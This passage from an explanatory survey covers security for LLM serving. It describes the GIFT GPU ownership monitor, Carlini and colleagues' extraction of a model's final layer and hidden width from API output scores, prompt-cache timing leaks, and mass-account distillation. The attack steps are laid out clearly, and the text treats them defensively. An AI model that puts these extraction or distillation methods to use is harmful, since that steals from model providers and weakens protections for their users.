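The monitor also records who owns each segment of GPU memory. The GPU runs many small programs called GPU kernels, which are unrelated to the Linux kernel. For each type, the researchers worked out in advance how data moves from its inputs to its outputs. Before a GPU kernel starts, the monitor checks who owns the inputs. If the GPU kernel would mix two users' data, the monitor blocks it; otherwise, the monitor records the owner of the output. It then encrypts the finished tokens with the owner's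 key. In the attack on Alice, the monitor would block any GPU kernel that combined her cache with Bob's request.

Tracking whole segments keeps the overhead low. Suppose a GPU kernel processes 32 requests, each stored as a row of 8,192 numbers. Tracking every number would take 262,144 ownership records, but GIFT needs only 32 because all the numbers in a row belong to the same user. The monitor also runs on the CPU, so it can check later kernels while the GPU runs earlier ones.

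Shi and colleagues tested GIFT with the model servers vLLM and DistServe on chat, programming and summarisation tasks. The models had 13 to 72 billion parameters. They also built GIFT-CC, a version that uses confidential computing to protect users' data from the machine's operator. The table gives the largest loss of throughput in each set of tests.

| Configuration | Compared with an ordinary server | Compared with a server already using confidential computing |
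|---|---|---|
| GIFT with vLLM | 4.1% | Not applicable |
| GIFT with DistServe | 2.3% | Not applicable |
| GIFT-CC with vLLM | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| GIFT-CC with DistServe | 6.7% | 2.4% |
| GIFT-CC with speculative decoding | 10.7% | 2.1% |

Speculative decoding speeds up a model by having a method that needs less compute propose tokens for the model to check. NVIDIA's confidential mode, rather than ownership tracking, caused most of the 10.7 percent loss. The team had only one GPU that supported this mode, so it did not use the mode when testing the 72-billion-parameter model, the closest match to the example.

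These tests measured speed. The researchers base their security claims on an analysis of the design, and they did not report an attempt by outsiders to break it. The monitor has only 5,600 lines of code, but GIFT-CC's security also depends on a Linux kernel of about a million lines, a GPU driver of 1.4 million and NVIDIA's CUDA runtime, whose size is unknown. People had to write the data-flow rules partly by hand. The current rules cover 29 families of GPU kernels, so a model that needs another family has to wait for a new rule.

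GIFT also changes how a company runs its service. If the example's gateway received only encrypted tokens, it could no longer scan prompts for harmful requests, and customers would need software that encrypts their prompts.

GIFT does not address timing leaks either. Zhou and colleagues cite attacks in which one customer infers another's prompts from how fast the server answers. Servers often save time by reusing cached results when two prompts start with the same text, so an unusually fast answer can reveal that someone else has already sent that text. An operator can stop sharing the cache between customers, but the server then has to repeat some calculations.

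GIFT protects users' data, not weights. However, the monitor loads the weights into GPU memory, so the part of the server that handles strangers' requests may not need access to them. A similar design could help prevent weight theft if the monitor also did not send weights back to that part. Shi and colleagues did not test this.

### What output scores reveal about the weights

Customers can sometimes recover part of a model without exploiting any software flaw. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated this on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

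To choose the next token, a language model first computes a list of d numbers, called h. The value of d is the model's hidden width. The model then multiplies h by its final matrix, W, to produce a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = W h

W has d columns and one row for each token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d, so the scores cannot all vary independently. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, each list of scores is a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane. In a larger model, the points lie in a subspace with at most d dimensions.

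An attacker can find d by sending many different prompts and collecting the scores. If the attacker puts n lists of scores side by side in a matrix Z, then

Z = W H

where the columns of H are the hidden lists for the n prompts. When n is larger than d, the number of independent directions in Z normally equals d. Real scores contain small rounding errors, so the attacker uses singular value decomposition, a standard calculation that measures how much the data varies in each direction. The values fall sharply after the first d directions.

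The same calculation recovers W itself, but only up to an unknown transformation. For any invertible d × d matrix A,

W h = (W A)(A⁻¹ h)

so W with the original hidden lists gives exactly the same scores as WA with transformed ones. The attacker learns WA but cannot tell which A is involved.

Most APIs showed only the scores of the few most likely tokens, usually as log-probabilities. Some also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Carlini and colleagues used both features to recover the full lists of scores a few tokens at a time. For less than $20, they extracted the whole final matrix, up to the unknown transformation, from two of OpenAI's smaller models, Ada and Babbage, and found hidden widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole matrix would cost less than $2,000.

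The attack recovers only the final layer. Suppose the example's model has a hidden width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The final matrix then has about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5 percent of the model, which is too little to run it. But knowing the hidden width gives competitors a good clue to the model's size.

After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs, which made the attack harder. One defence in the paper is to reject requests that ask for log-probabilities and adjust scores at the same time. A slower version of the attack works without log-probabilities if customers can still adjust scores, so hiding log-probabilities alone is not enough. The example's gateway could remove both options from requests, although some honest customers use log-probabilities to judge how confident a model is.

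### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Distillation trains one model on another's answers. The new model has different weights but can learn much of what the original can do. Anthropic acknowledges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that distillation is common and legitimate, and that AI companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Disputes arise when someone distils another company's model without permission.

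In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said the companies did this to improve their own models and violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of "corporate law", but the Anthropic statement it quoted mentioned only the terms and restrictions. TechInformed reported that none of the three had responded publicly by publication.

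The numbers and the names of the companies come from Anthropic, which competes with all three. Anthropic can examine its own account records, so it is well placed to notice a coordinated campaign, but the two news reports repeat its figures without confirming them independently. Even an accurate count of exchanges would not show how much of the material the companies used for training or how much their models improved as a result.

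If the figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, or 22 a day over a month, which could easily be one programmer's normal use. The same campaign would be much more visible on a small service. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, the example's server, at 2,000 tokens per second, would have to run continuously for three months to produce 16 million answers.

Rate limits for each account do little against a campaign that uses thousands of accounts. A company can also look for accounts that share payment details or network addresses, or that send similar prompts, and apply one limit to the whole group. Resellers, which Zhou and colleagues include among the intermediaries that pass requests between developers and model providers, make this harder because a single reseller account may represent many unrelated customers. If the company blocks that account, it also cuts off the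 honest customers.

Less detailed outputs make copying less efficient. Log-probabilities help train an imitation because they show the probabilities the original model assigned to several possible tokens, not just the one it generated. A company can withhold them, along with the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering. But it still has to deliver the answers customers pay for, and these are enough for distillation.

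Account checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts, but attackers can use false or borrowed identities. A company that sells the example's model to thirty businesses can verify each one and agree on a monthly volume. A public service with free trials cannot check every user that closely, but it can require proof of identity before allowing heavy use.

There is little evidence about how well such defences work in practice. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, researchers tested defences on commercial services less than half as often as they tested attacks.
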